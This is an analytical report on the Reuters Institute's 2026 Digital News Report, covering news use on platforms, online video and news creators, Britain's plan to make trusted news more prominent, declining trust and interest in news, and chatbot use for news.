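In Britain, 40% of respondents use social media for news each week, 14 percentage points below the global figure. British newspapers, television and radio have each lost many of their news users since 2013, but Egan said at the launch that the reach of British news brands had changed little this year.

Publishers' sites and apps still lead only in some markets in Europe and in East and Southeast Asia, so they do not lead in Kenya. But the Kenyan sample excludes people over 50, who in most countries rely most on television, so part of the contrast with Britain comes from comparing Kenyans aged 50 and under with Britons of all ages.

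### Who makes the news on platforms

The most serious objection to the headline is that platforms and publishers don't really compete for the same role. Facebook, for example, employs no reporters to cover a war. If most of the news people see there comes from newspapers and broadcasters, publishers have kept their audience but lost control of where people see their work.

The survey can't settle this, since the figure would be 54% whether publishers made nine-tenths of what those people saw or only a tenth. Meta's decision strengthens the objection. If Facebook's news use grew because publishers' posts became more prominent, some of the rise recorded for platforms comes from more people seeing publishers' work.

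Publishers' share also seems to be shrinking, at least for some subjects. The Reuters Institute reports that the business newspaper *Nikkei* examined election videos before Japan's 2026 snap election and found that anonymous creators' videos accounted for 55% of all views. In Poland, the former president Andrzej Duda reached viewers without an established broadcaster by launching a series on Kanał Zero, a YouTube news channel with 2.2 million subscribers. Neither example gives a figure for news in general. It can also be hard to say whether a viewer is getting news from a creator or a news agency, because creators often build on mainstream reporting, as Robinson pointed out at the launch. They were not in Iran during the war, but they used video that journalists had filmed there.

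Egan said it still matters where people get their news, because publishers can earn most on their own sites. Robinson, giving a publisher's view, said newsrooms still own their content but find it harder to make money from people who see it elsewhere. Kamal Ahmed, who runs *Fortune*'s editorial operation in Britain and Europe, said social media was very difficult to earn from and that the real value came from events, newsletters and magazines.

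Control may matter to publishers as much as money, since one that depends on Facebook may have gained readers in 2025 because Meta changed a formula, and could lose them the same way. Loyalty is harder to judge from the survey. Egan said at the launch that people still trust established news brands despite a more distant relationship with them, which suggests that reading a newspaper's work on a platform does not destroy its reputation. The newspaper may still lose subscribers, however. Tobitt reports that the Institute attributes the stalled growth in reader payments partly to the long decline in the use of publishers' own sites and apps.

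## Survey answers on single platforms, online video and news creators

Facebook is still the most widely used network for news. On average across all 48 markets, 43% of respondents got news there in the last week, compared with 34% on YouTube, 26% on Instagram and 20% on TikTok. These figures come from the March repoll. They add up to 123%, so many people must get news on more than one network.

Slightly more people use YouTube than Facebook, but Facebook leads for news because a larger share of its users see news there. Tobitt's figures for people using each platform for any purpose cover 47 markets, so the last column below is approximate.

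| Network | Use for any purpose | Use for news | News users as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 67% | 43% | 64% |
| YouTube | 69% | 34% | 49% |
| Instagram | 53% | 26% | 49% |
| TikTok | 37% | 20% | 54% |

General use of TikTok has grown most, by 22 percentage points in five years, and Instagram's has grown by 11 points. X, formerly Twitter, has lost 7 points and now reaches 17%. Its use for news has held steady at 11% in the 12 markets the Institute uses for long-term trends, which suggests that most people who left X were not there for news.

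### Why other figures circulate

The 12 markets also give lower figures for the other networks: 24% for YouTube, 23% for Instagram and 12% for TikTok. These figures are correct and suit comparisons over time, such as TikTok's rise as a news source from 1% in 2020. But Tobitt prints them near figures for all markets, so a hurried reader could mistake 12% for TikTok's global reach.

If TikTok averages 12% in those 12 markets and 20% in all 48, it must average about 23% in the other 36 ((48 × 20 − 12 × 12) ÷ 36), making it almost twice as common a news source there. The same calculation gives 27% for Instagram and 37% for YouTube. YouTube's clear lead over Instagram comes from those 36 markets, because the two are nearly level in the other 12.

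Tobitt writes that TikTok's use for news among 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 32% to 42% in a year, but those figures are for Instagram, as the executive summary states. The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, at least if it comes from the same 12 markets. The repoll would have reached about 1,200 people of that age there, so chance could explain a change of only about 3 points.

### Online news video

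In 45 of the 48 markets, more people watch news video online each week than watch news on broadcast television. The averages are 77% and 52%. This 25-point gap is much wider than the two-point gap in the headline comparison of television with social media and video networks.

Most of this viewing happens on platforms. Tobitt reports that 69% of respondents watch news-related videos on social media or video networks, up 14 points since 2021, while 23% watch them on publishers' own sites, down 10 points. In his chapter on video, *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (Reuters Institute, 2026), Craig T. Robertson reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share watching news video rose 7 points on TikTok, 5 on Instagram, 3 on Facebook and 2 on YouTube, and fell 5 points on publishers' sites. Nielsen (2026), in *2026 Digital News Report out*, describes a 5-point fall on publishers' sites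 as this year's change, but he probably means the same three-year fall.

The 69% who watched news-related videos on social media and video networks is higher than the headline figure of 54% who said they had used those networks as a source of news. At least 15% of respondents therefore watched such videos there without naming the networks as a source. Some may have remembered clips only when asked about video. Others may regard a clip about an election as entertainment, or think of a source as something they choose to consult. The measured share of people who get news on platforms depends heavily on how YouGov words the question.

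#### Where people watch most

Thailand, Indonesia, Peru and South Africa have the highest shares of people watching online news video each week, at more than 80%. The share is around half in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, though Britain's has grown from 40% in 2021. The Reuters Institute attributes Thailand's high figure partly to its young population, heavy use of phones and platforms, and cheap mobile data. Autoplay probably adds to it, since respondents may have "watched" a video only because it began before they could scroll past.

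The share of respondents who watch news videos on YouTube is 54% in Africa, 47% in Asia and 24% in Europe. Part of the difference comes from the samples, which exclude people over 50 in Kenya and Nigeria.

About a third of African respondents (32%) and a quarter of Asian ones (26%) watch news videos on publishers' sites, compared with around a fifth in Europe and the Americas. Platform viewing is also highest in Africa and Asia, so platform video probably doesn't simply take viewers away from publishers' sites. People in these two regions seem to watch more news video everywhere online. However, we can't learn much about change over time by comparing regions, and the average for publishers' sites has been falling.

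#### Reach and minutes

All these percentages measure reach, the share of people who watched at least once in a week, so online video's 25-point lead over television cannot establish which kind of news people spend more time watching. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 52 watch television news and 77 watch online news video each week. If the television viewers averaged 100 minutes a week and the online viewers 30, both invented figures, television would account for 5,200 minutes and online video for 2,310.

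Robertson writes that the survey results cannot be used to estimate how much of the video viewing on platforms goes to established publishers. Broadcasters may therefore have lost fewer viewers for their journalism than the decline of television suggests.

#### YouTube and TikTok

People use the two main video networks differently. TikTok is built around a feed of short clips, while YouTube also carries interviews and programmes that can last an hour or more.

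YouTube and TikTok also differ in whether people go there for news. Among people who get news on YouTube, 55% go there for it, while 54% of TikTok's news users come across it when they are there for other reasons. The difference is modest, because up to 46% of TikTok's news users may go there for news and up to 45% of YouTube's may come across it by accident.

Jim Egan made a broader version of this point in an interview summarised in the newsletter of Aspen Digital, a programme of the American non-profit Aspen Institute. He described news as increasingly a feature inside products that people already use for something else. This description fits TikTok better than YouTube. A publisher can try to attract YouTube viewers with a clear title and a thorough report, since many of them are looking for news. On TikTok, it has to interest people who opened the app for something else, such as cooking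 videos.

#### Television sets that play YouTube

Smart TVs, which connect to the internet and run apps, make it harder to separate television from video networks. Someone who watches a Channel 4 News report through the YouTube app on a smart TV could reasonably tell YouGov that they used television, a video network or both. As more people watch YouTube this way, some of the apparent move from television to platforms may be taking place on the same screen.

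The overlap already seems important in Britain. The BBC and YouTube each had 19% of video viewing in the third quarter of 2025, and Netflix had 10%, according to government figures quoted in *Defend public service broadcasters* (2026), from The Freelance, a magazine of the National Union of Journalists' London freelance branch. These shares cover every kind of video, so they do not show that YouTube matches the BBC for news. The BBC has also agreed to make programmes specifically for YouTube, so some YouTube viewing will be of BBC programmes.

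### News creators

Many of the videos people watch on platforms come from news creators. In the week before the survey, 27% of respondents got news from creators who focus on news, and 46% got news from creators of any kind. The 19-point difference is the share who, among creators, got news only from those who focus on other subjects, such as a comedian who jokes about the budget or a gamer who comments on an election.

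Of the 27% of respondents who use news-focused creators, 47% said that creators met most or all of their news needs, which works out to about 13% of all respondents. Only 3% of respondents said creators met all their needs.

In the Reuters Institute chapter *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026), Nic Newman writes that even among people who use creators, only a small proportion have most or all of their needs met. That fits the 13% figure for all respondents but not the 47% figure for users. Combining the chapter's results with those Tobitt reports gives the share of users in three countries.

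| Respondents | Use news creators | Most or all news needs met | Share of creators' users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All markets | 27% | 13% | 47% |
| Thailand | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| United States | 32% | 15% | 47% |
| Britain | 18% | 6% | 33% |

The British figure of 6% is well below the matching global figure of 13%, and the American figure of 15% is slightly above it. Tobitt compares them instead with a global figure of 3%, which makes both countries look unusually dependent on creators because it covers only people who have all their needs met.

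People who say creators meet most or all of their news needs may still use other sources, such as radio, and people who get news only from creators may feel that they are missing a lot. In Kenya, 33% say creators meet most or all of their needs, but only about 7% get news from creators alone. In the United States, the figures are 15% and 3%.

#### Four kinds of creator landscape

YouGov asked respondents in every market to name the creators they follow. The Reuters Institute uses the most common names to distinguish four creator landscapes, but warns that many countries fit more than one.

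In politically divided countries such as the United States, Brazil and Poland, the best-known creators tend to be partisan commentators. Nick Shirley, a 24-year-old right-wing American with almost two million YouTube subscribers, published a video in December 2025 that alleged fraud at childcare centres run by Somalis in Minnesota. It had more than 100 million views. Vice President J. D. Vance promoted it and federal investigations followed, although the evidence for the alleged fraud was limited.

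Elsewhere, creators criticize those in power, often because the government controls much of the established media. In Hungary, Péter Magyar used personal, unscripted posts to accuse the ruling party of corruption, and he later defeated Prime Minister Viktor Orbán in an election. Magyar and Nikolas Ferreira, the creator Brazilians mention most, are both politicians, so the category includes people seeking votes as well as people who report or explain events.

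France is the clearest example of a country where young creators shape the news. Hugo Travers, known as HugoDécrypte, explains politics and world affairs in short, neutral videos. He reaches 28% of people under 35, twice as many as the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper *Le Figaro*. TF1 has since partnered with another YouTuber, Gaspard G, to make political interviews for the 2027 election.

Independent news creators are rarer in Northern Europe and Japan, where populations are older, fewer people use social media for news and established brands remain strong. Respondents there often name journalists who have adopted a creator's style. Jan Böhmermann, for example, presents a weekly satirical show for the German public broadcaster ZDF and co-hosts a popular podcast. In Ireland, Canada and Switzerland, people often follow foreign creators such as the American podcaster Joe Rogan.

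The landscapes usefully describe who is prominent, but some of the conclusions about their audiences rest on few people. Americans who get news only from creators are more likely than others to place themselves on the far left or far right, and the Institute suggests that relying only on creators could reinforce extreme views. This group is 3% of a sample of about 2,000, or around 60 people. Even in a random sample, a percentage near 50% for a group this small would have a margin of error of almost 13 points. It is also possible that people who already hold extreme views leave established media and then turn to creators.

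### Do creators replace publishers?

The Institute argues that creators mostly add to publishers' audiences. They comment on or explain stories but seldom break them, so their viewers still have a use for newspapers and broadcasters. Nielsen, a co-author of the report, says people do not necessarily use creators at the expense of news organisations, and notes that those who follow creators use more traditional media than the average respondent.

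This result is striking because creators' followers are disproportionately young, and young people generally use less television and print, so one would expect these followers to use both less than average. It is good evidence against the idea that most people who follow creators have given up on publishers.

But it cannot show that publishers lose nothing, because people who are keen on news tend to use more of every source, including creators. For example, half the population might be enthusiasts who use four traditional sources a week, while the other half use two. If each enthusiast replaced one traditional source with a creator, the average would fall from three traditional sources to 2.5. Creators' followers would still use three, which is more than average.

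A fairer comparison would match people who follow creators with people of the same age and interest in news who don't. It would still miss changes in time spent, because someone who cuts her television news from five evenings a week to one still counts as a weekly user. The best evidence would come from surveying the same people for several years to see what they drop after they start watching a creator. The Digital News Report samples new people each year, but repeating these questions would at least show whether publishers lose users faster in the markets where creators gain them.

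Replacement may also differ between countries and age groups. HugoDécrypte's lead over TF1 among young French people does not prove that he took viewers from TF1, since many of his viewers might otherwise have watched no news. This distinction makes little practical difference to a broadcaster that hopes to attract those people.

### Britain's plan to make established news more visible

The British government wants platforms to show people more news from established publishers. In June 2026 the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published *Watch this Space*, a green paper, which invites comments on possible policies before the government decides. The government's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media* gives concern about false information as a reason for this. It also cites Ofcom figures, according to which social media are the main way three-quarters of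 people aged 16 to 24 get news.

In July 2025, before the green paper, Ofcom's *Public service content should be findable on YouTube* (2025) had already recommended making public service broadcasters' programmes easy to find on other companies' platforms. The regulator warned that traditional public service television was endangered.

The UK government is considering requiring platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok to make news from the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 and other trusted providers easier to find in feeds and searches, according to Reuters' *UK considers forcing social media firms to prioritise trusted news* (2026). Tobitt reported in *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube and social feeds* (2026) that national and local newspapers could also benefit. One option would put their work near the top of the results in searches for news. Savage reported in *The Guardian*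 article *UK plans to give established media more visibility on YouTube and TikTok* (2026) that ministers were also considering special rules for times of unrest or crisis.

David Wheeldon, YouTube's head of public policy in Europe, said the rules would force the platform to put "government-picked channels" ahead of what viewers came to watch, according to Creator Handbook's *U.K. considers boosting established media on YouTube and TikTok*. He called this unfair to users, creators and the rest of journalism. It is also difficult to define a trusted provider. A small local news site or a careful independent creator could lose views to a large newspaper because the newspaper is on an official list.

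The Freelance supports the plan and replies that YouTube's algorithm already decides much of what people see. This argument is stronger for feeds than for searches. Someone who searches YouTube for a particular creator has made a choice, and a rule that put the BBC first would interfere with it. But many of TikTok's news users did not come for news, and the company's software chose the clips they saw.

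That difference also affects how much the plan could achieve. Better search rankings would mainly help publishers reach people who are already looking for news, which is more common on YouTube. Reaching people who aren't looking for news would require changing their feeds, which would interfere more with the platforms' business. Either change could raise publishers' views without bringing more people to their own sites and apps, and could even increase the survey's figure for social media and video networks, as Meta's decision to show more news on Facebook probably did.

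No such duty is in place yet. Savage reported that Ian Murray, the media minister when the plan appeared, hoped platforms would cooperate but said the government could legislate if they did not. The consultation closed on 31 August 2026, and DCMS promises final policy positions afterwards on its consultation page, *Watch this space*. According to *DCMS published its long-awaited Media Green Paper* (2026), by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, ministers have left many of the main decisions to a later white paper, with no timetable. In late September, when Taylor's *Platforms Will Push Back* (2026) examined whether the duty was workable, it was still only a possibility.

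## Survey answers on trust, interest and false information

Britain's plan assumes that people can recognise trusted news when a platform shows it to them, but only 30% of British respondents to the 2026 survey agreed that you can trust most news most of the time. The global figure was 37%, down from 40% in each of the previous three years and the lowest since the Institute began asking in 2015.

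YouGov asks respondents to think about news as a whole in their country, then shows them the statement "I think you can trust most news most of the time" with five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 37% are those who tend to agree or strongly agree. The other 63% include people who chose the middle answer, "neither agree nor disagree", so not all of them distrust the news. The trust figure also falls when someone moves from "tend to agree" to the middle answer, even if nobody has become hostile to journalists.

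Earlier editions of the Digital News Report show how trust has moved since 2019.

| Year | Trust in news, average of all markets |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 42% |
| 2020 | 38% |
| 2021 | 44% |
| 2022 | 42% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 40% each year |
| 2026 | 37% |

Trust in news in 2026 is 7 percentage points below its 2021 level but only 1 point below 2020. The comparison with 2021 makes the decline look steep because trust jumped in the first year of the pandemic, when many people depended on the news for health advice. The 3-point fall in a single year, after three years without change, is more remarkable than the record low.

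### Where trust fell

According to the University of Oxford, trust in news fell in 29 of the 48 markets, and by 5 points or more in 19 of them. GIJN counts falls in 38 markets because it includes those too small for the Institute to treat as meaningful. The largest falls were in the Philippines (10 points), Ireland (9), and Poland, Thailand and Peru (8 each). Trust fell by 5 points in both Britain and the United States, leaving it at 25% among Americans overall and 15% among those on the political right.

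GIJN lists five markets where trust rose: Kenya by 3 points, Japan and Spain by 2, and Germany and Singapore by 1. Only Kenya's rise is large enough to take seriously under the Institute's rule of thumb.

The Philippine figures show why it is risky to read too much into one year. Trust there was 27% in 2020, 38% in 2025 and 28% in 2026, according to VERA Files (2026), a Philippine fact-checking organisation. The 2026 fall was the largest in the survey, yet it left trust one point above its 2020 level. A 10-point fall is too large to be sampling noise, but trust that rises and falls this much within six years probably depends heavily on events.

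Jim Egan was also surprised, telling an audience in Bonn that "data shouldn't move that much in a year," according to DW. Chance is unlikely to explain the global fall. If trust had been equally likely to rise or fall in each of the 43 markets where it changed, the odds of 38 or more falls would be less than one in a million. A fault in the survey is harder to rule out, because it could lower the figures in many countries at once. For example, a larger number of distrustful people might have joined the online panels.

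### American surveys with other samples

Two long-running US surveys of trust in news use randomly selected participants rather than volunteers. The polling company Gallup telephones Americans and asks how much trust and confidence they have in the mass media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". Pew asks members of its panel how much they trust the information they get from national news organisations.

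| Survey | Answers that count as trust | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital News Report | Agree that you can trust most news most of the time | 30% (early 2025) | 25% (early 2026) |
| Gallup | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" | 31% (September 2024) | 28% (September 2025) |
| Pew | "A lot" or "some" | 67% (March 2025) | 56% (later in 2025) |

Pew's trust figure is about twice as high as the other two, mainly because it counts anyone with at least "some" trust. Trust fell in all three surveys. Gallup's 3-point drop could be chance in a sample of about 1,000 people, but it continues a long decline from around 70% in the 1970s. Pew's 11-point drop is far too large to be chance.

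These surveys make it unlikely that a fault in YouGov's panel caused the American fall, but they can't confirm the falls in Ireland or Thailand. The partisan divide also appears in more than one survey. Gallup found in 2025 that 51% of Democrats trusted the mass media, compared with 8% of Republicans.

### More news from less trusted places

Egan partly attributes the decline to people now getting more of their news from platforms, which they trust less. GIJN agrees and gives the 2026 figures.

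| News in general or on a service | Share who trust it | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|
| News overall | 37% | n/a |
| News in search engines | 32% | 5pp |
| News on social media | 22% | 15pp |
| News in AI chatbots' answers | 20% | 17pp |

The chatbot figure includes the opinions of many people who have never used one for news.

A simple calculation, which is not a survey result, illustrates roughly how much the change of sources could affect trust. Weekly use of social media and video networks for news rose by 3 points in the last year. Suppose that 3 in every 100 people moved all their news reading to social media, and that their trust in news in general fell from the average level to the level of trust in news on social media. If nobody else's trust changed, overall trust would fall by 3% of the 15-point gap, or 0.45 points. The actual fall was almost seven times as large. For the change of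 sources to cause a fall of that size, 20 in every 100 people would have had to move in a single year.

The calculation overstates how much this explains, because most people who start to get news on Facebook keep their other sources. Over five years, the effect is larger but still modest. The share of people whose main news source is social media or video networks has risen by 8 points, which on the same assumptions would lower trust by 1.2 points, about a sixth of the fall since 2021.

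The pattern across countries doesn't fit well either. Trust fell in 29 markets, but use of the networks for news rose in only 22, so trust must have fallen in at least seven markets where that use did not rise. In Brazil, both trust in news and use of social media for news have fallen sharply over the last decade.

Social media could lower trust in ways that the calculation misses and the survey can't measure. Someone who still watches the evening bulletin might come to trust the news less if she sees TikTok clips every day accusing the broadcaster of lying, even though her sources have hardly changed. Platforms might also make it harder to tell a careful report from a careless one when both appear in the same feed. If either effect is strong, a modest increase in social media use could reduce trust among many people.

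### Distrust of other institutions

News organisations may also be losing trust because people trust public institutions less in general. For *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (2025), the political scientist Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues collected surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. They found that trust in parliaments fell by around nine points in democracies between 1990 and 2019. Trust in the police rose over the same period, which suggests that the decline does not extend to all institutions.

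News may suffer from distrust of politics in particular, because politicians appear in so much of it. According to GIJN, 70% of respondents in 26 countries said that governments and politicians have an undue influence on the news. The same share said this of media owners, 59% of advertisers and 57% of experts. The figure for experts is odd, because most editors would regard listening to experts as part of the job. Some respondents may have been naming groups they think influence the news, without objecting to all of that influence.

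The 2026 Trust Barometer, an annual survey of 28 countries by the public relations company Edelman, describes people retreating into familiar circles. About seven in ten were unwilling or hesitant to trust someone who differed from them in values, background, sources of information or approach to social problems. For them, "most news" will include a lot of work by people they are reluctant to trust.

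This helps explain why trust might decline over decades. It is less useful for explaining a 3-point fall in one year, since trust in parliaments took almost three decades to fall 9 points. Political events in particular countries are a more plausible explanation. VERA Files notes that the Digital News Report warns against treating the decline only as a judgment on newsrooms and points to "political instability, divisive elections" and a more fragmented supply of information in the countries with the largest falls. Thailand's Constitutional Court removed the prime minister in August 2025, and Peru's Congress removed its president that October.

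But instability doesn't explain every change in trust. Ireland had a presidential election in 2025 but nothing like the upheaval in Peru, and trust fell more in Ireland. In Kenya, trust rose after a year in which people died in protests against the government. Instability may still be the correct explanation for some countries, such as Peru and Thailand, but it can't account for the whole global change.

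### What publishers do

Some people distrust the news because of how journalists have covered a subject they care about, such as immigration, climate change or the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned in November 2025 after criticism of how its programme *Panorama* had edited a speech by Donald Trump. YouGov began its fieldwork about two months later, so the affair may have contributed to the 5-point fall in trust in Britain. But trust fell just as much in the United States, where the BBC is a much less important source.

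It seems more likely that a few international stories dominated the news everywhere and annoyed large parts of the audience than that publishers in 29 countries all became noticeably worse in the same year. A publisher may be unable to avoid annoying some of its audience. If half of its critics think its immigration coverage is too hostile to migrants and the other half think it hides the problems migration causes, any change will please some and confirm the suspicions of others.

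In at least one of the countries with the largest falls in trust, trust in particular newspapers and broadcasters mostly did not fall, although complaints about their coverage should reduce this trust as well.

### Trust in named brands

In the Philippines, trust in news overall fell by 10 points, while trust in individual brands changed by anywhere from a 4-point fall to a 3-point rise. The same people answered both sets of questions. Filipinos seem to have become much more doubtful about news in general but to trust the outlets they know about as much as before.

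The Institute reports a similar contrast across the five markets where overall trust fell most, which also include Ireland, Poland, Thailand and Peru. This contrast is the best evidence that publishers' own conduct did not cause the decline. It also makes a sampling fault less likely, because suddenly having more distrustful people in the sample would probably have lowered the brands' scores as well.

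The contrast arises partly because the two questions work differently. YouGov asks respondents to rate each brand's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, and the Institute counts scores of 6 or more as trust, leaving out people who have never heard of the brand. The questions therefore produce different levels of trust even when opinions are the same, which may partly explain why Brazilian brands score well above news in general. Changes from year to year are easier to compare, but a small change of opinion can still affect one figure and not the other. For example, a Filipina who lowers her rating of a broadcaster from 8 to 7 still counts as trusting it, but if she also moves from "tend to agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" about news in general, she no longer counts as trusting the news.

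Respondents asked about "most news" may also be thinking of rumours on Facebook, partisan channels and websites they would never choose to visit, whereas the brand questions cover only well-known outlets. Trust in news could therefore fall because people see more unreliable material from elsewhere, even if the quality of the established outlets has not changed.

This is better news for publishers than the headline figure, but trust in a brand is worth little to the business if people see its work less often. Ratings from people who only recognise the name may also reflect an old reputation. Someone who has not opened a newspaper for five years could still give it a score of 7.

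### Less interest and more avoidance

Interest in news has fallen further than trust. The share of respondents who said they were very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026, a drop of more than a fifth. The rest chose weaker answers, such as "somewhat interested", so most of them have not necessarily stopped following events.

In 2026, 42% of respondents said they sometimes or often actively try to avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. The share was 40% in 2025, but the Institute treats a change that small as meaningless. The most common reason people gave in 2025 was that news had a bad effect on their mood. Others said they felt worn out by the amount of news or that there was too much about war.

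People who avoid the news can still use it regularly, so the 42% figure measures discomfort with news more than lack of use. Someone who reads a newspaper at breakfast and then mutes the word "war" on Instagram could truthfully say that she often avoids the news, and she may be better informed than someone who never avoids it because he barely notices it.

Trust and interest may affect each other. People who think the news is unreliable have less reason to follow it, and people who follow it less have fewer chances to see good reporting. But many people who avoid the news give reasons unrelated to accuracy, so correcting every mistake might not keep a reader who finds accurate news about a war too depressing.

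### Worry about false information

The share of people who worry about false information rose by 4 points in a year, to 62%. YouGov asks people whether they agree that, when thinking about online news, they are concerned about what is real and what is fake on the internet. It does not ask whether they have seen anything false, and people use "fake" for many things, from an invented quotation to an accurate report they consider biased.

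The rise is therefore weak evidence that people saw more false information. They may have done so, especially since realistic AI-made videos became easy to produce in late 2025, or they may have heard more warnings about it. A government campaign about misinformation could raise the figure even if the amount of false information stayed the same.

Worry about the internet could also help explain why trust in news in general fell while trust in named brands did not. People who can no longer tell whether a clip of a politician is real have good reason to trust "most news" less and to rely more on an outlet they know. In the 2025 edition, people most often said they would go to a news source they trusted to check something they suspected was false. Few said they would go to social media or a chatbot.

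### Impartial news and public service media

45% of people still say they prefer news that does not take a side. The rest do not all want partisan news, since they could also choose news that challenges their views or say that they did not know.

A stated preference for impartial news is hard to interpret. A committed conservative and a committed socialist can both ask for impartial news and each mean the channel that the other thinks is biased. People may also choose impartiality because it seems the more respectable answer. Those who follow partisan news creators may want impartial reporting from a broadcaster and strong opinions from a commentator, much as newspaper readers have long bought both in one paper.

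Public service media, such as the BBC and Germany's ARD, usually have a legal duty to be impartial. GIJN reports that 37% of respondents across 26 countries think these organisations have a positive effect on their country, and 22% a negative one. The other 41% or so have no clear view. Those who approve most often mention access for everyone, trustworthiness, support for democracy and investigative reporting.

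Opinions of public service media differ greatly between left and right in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States. A broadcaster could therefore gain supporters on one side and lose them on the other without any change in its average score. This would be a serious problem for an organisation that everyone pays for.

### Spain before its election

Eduardo Suárez's briefing for the Reuters Institute, published six days before Spain's general election on 29 November 2026, describes many of these divisions in Spain. Trust and interest in news have both fallen sharply over the decade, though trust rose slightly this year. Worry about online misinformation is at its highest level so far, and many Spaniards criticise the coverage of climate change and immigration. Trust in the public broadcaster, RTVE, depends heavily on a person's politics.

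The decline in trust in Spain is also hard to blame on a rush to social media, because weekly use of social media for news has fallen by 13 points since its peak in 2016. Over the decade, television lost 23 points, news websites 28 and print 35, though television still leads with 56%. Social media has become more important mainly because Spaniards have given up other sources faster.

In 2017, about three-quarters of Spaniards aged 18 to 24 used social media for news, and nearly as many used news websites (72%) and television (70%). Social media use has since fallen to 59%, while television and news websites have fallen further, to 38% each. Now 19% of young Spaniards use AI chatbots for news, more than the 15% who read print. Young people are also less interested in news and more critical of it than older people, according to the briefing.

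People's main news source also varies with how they vote. Television is the main source for 47% of people who voted in 2023 for either of the two traditional parties, the centre-left PSOE and the centre-right PP. Voters for the far-right party Vox are much more likely than PSOE and PP voters to rely mainly on social media (32%). In the Institute's 2025 data, Vox voters were also more likely than others to get news on WhatsApp and Telegram, where messages often come from friends or channels that people have chosen to join.

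The survey can't establish whether these channels make Vox voters distrust RTVE, or whether Vox voters turn to them because they already consider the public broadcaster a mouthpiece of a left-wing government. Both may happen at once.

In Spain, 44% of respondents got news in the week before the survey by opening the Google app or Chrome, or by swiping right on an Android phone. These all give access to Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos that Google selects to match a person's interests. This news use is hard to class as either publisher or social media use, because Google chooses the items but many of the articles come from publishers. A reader who distrusts the selection may blame the news in general.

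### Trust and trustworthiness

Low trust does not prove that the news is bad. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that societies should aim for well-placed trust, given to people and institutions that deserve it, rather than just more trust. By that standard, a country is worse off if everyone believes a dishonest press than if people doubt it.

American figures show that trust can change a lot without a matching change in the news. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in the mass media fell from 32% in 2015 to 14% in 2016, when Donald Trump regularly attacked journalists during his presidential campaign. American journalism had faults in both years, but its accuracy is unlikely to have fallen by half. Republicans and Democrats also rate the same national press very differently.

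Comparisons between countries have the same difficulty. Ireland regularly ranks near the top of the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index and Singapore usually ranks in the lower half, yet trust fell by 9 points in Ireland and rose by 1 in Singapore. News outlets in a free press are not always accurate, but they can report each other's mistakes and the government's scandals, which gives people more reasons to be suspicious. Where outlets rarely do this, people may trust them partly because they hear less about what the outlets get wrong.

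Distrust of news may be justified. A person whose feed contains more invented stories than it did a year ago is right to trust "most news" less, and a community that newspapers have repeatedly misrepresented has good reason for doubt. The Digital News Report supplies trust scores but no measure of each outlet's accuracy, so it cannot show whether people trust the right sources. To find out, researchers would have to check a sample of each outlet's reports for errors and compare the results with its trust score.

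## AI chatbots as a source of news: survey answers and tests of accuracy

The Reuters Institute asked people how far they trust the news they get from AI chatbots, and journalists at public broadcasters checked a large sample of chatbots' answers for errors.

Across the 48 markets, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news in the week before the survey, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% named AI as their main news source. This means roughly one in ten of those who use chatbots for news rely on them as their main source, compared with more than half of those who use social media and video networks for news.

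### What the 10% leaves out

The 10% are people who chose to get news from a standalone chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The figure excludes the AI-written summaries that search engines now put above their results, which many people read without opening a chatbot. Someone who searches Google for the causes of the war in Iran and reads the AI summary counts as a search user.

Google calls these summaries AI Overviews. By March 2026 it offered them in every surveyed market except France, according to the chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026). Google withholds them from some searches, particularly those about breaking news, and shows a row of original reports instead. Searches for the background to a story can still produce a summary. People may therefore see AI summaries on searches they don't think of as news, even though many of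 the most obvious news searches don't show them.

Later surveys suggest that many people see such summaries. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) reports a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries in August and September 2026, in which 57% of respondents had seen AI-written answers in search results in the last week. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that 60% of American adults read AI Overviews. Both figures include summaries on any subject, so the share who read an AI summary of something in the news must be smaller, but it could still be several times the share who ask a chatbot for news.

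In the nine-country survey, 49% of respondents had come across at least one AI feature on a news site or app. In the week before the survey, one in five had seen a bullet-point news summary written by AI, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026).

Survey counts of people who get news from chatbots may leave out even some who deliberately ask about it, because respondents decide for themselves what news is. Simon reports that 24% of respondents used AI to research a topic, 20% to get advice and 18% to answer factual questions. A woman who asks ChatGPT how a new tax will affect her pension may call that research or advice, although a newspaper would cover the same tax as news.

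### Who uses chatbots for news

Ten percent of respondents use chatbots for news, including 16% of those under 35 and 7% of those who are older. These figures imply that about a third of respondents are under 35 and that this group makes up about half of the users. Use falls from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest. It grew most among people aged 25 to 34, by 4 percentage points in a year.

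Differences between countries are just as large, with 14% of people using chatbots for news in South Korea and 4% in Britain. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through platforms. The Institute found no growth in the United States, Britain, France or Germany.

People who use chatbots for news follow it more closely than average. Among those who get news most often, whom the Reuters Institute calls news lovers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. The share is 19% among people extremely interested in news and 7% among those not very interested. Use is also higher on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%), which the Institute attributes to greater interest in news among people with strong views.

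This makes it unlikely that most users have given up newspapers and broadcasters for ChatGPT. But as with news creators, enthusiasts could be replacing one of their many sources and still use more sources than the average person.

Careless survey answers could produce part of the same pattern. A panel member who ticks almost every box to finish quickly will look like someone who uses many news sources, is extremely interested in news and uses chatbots.

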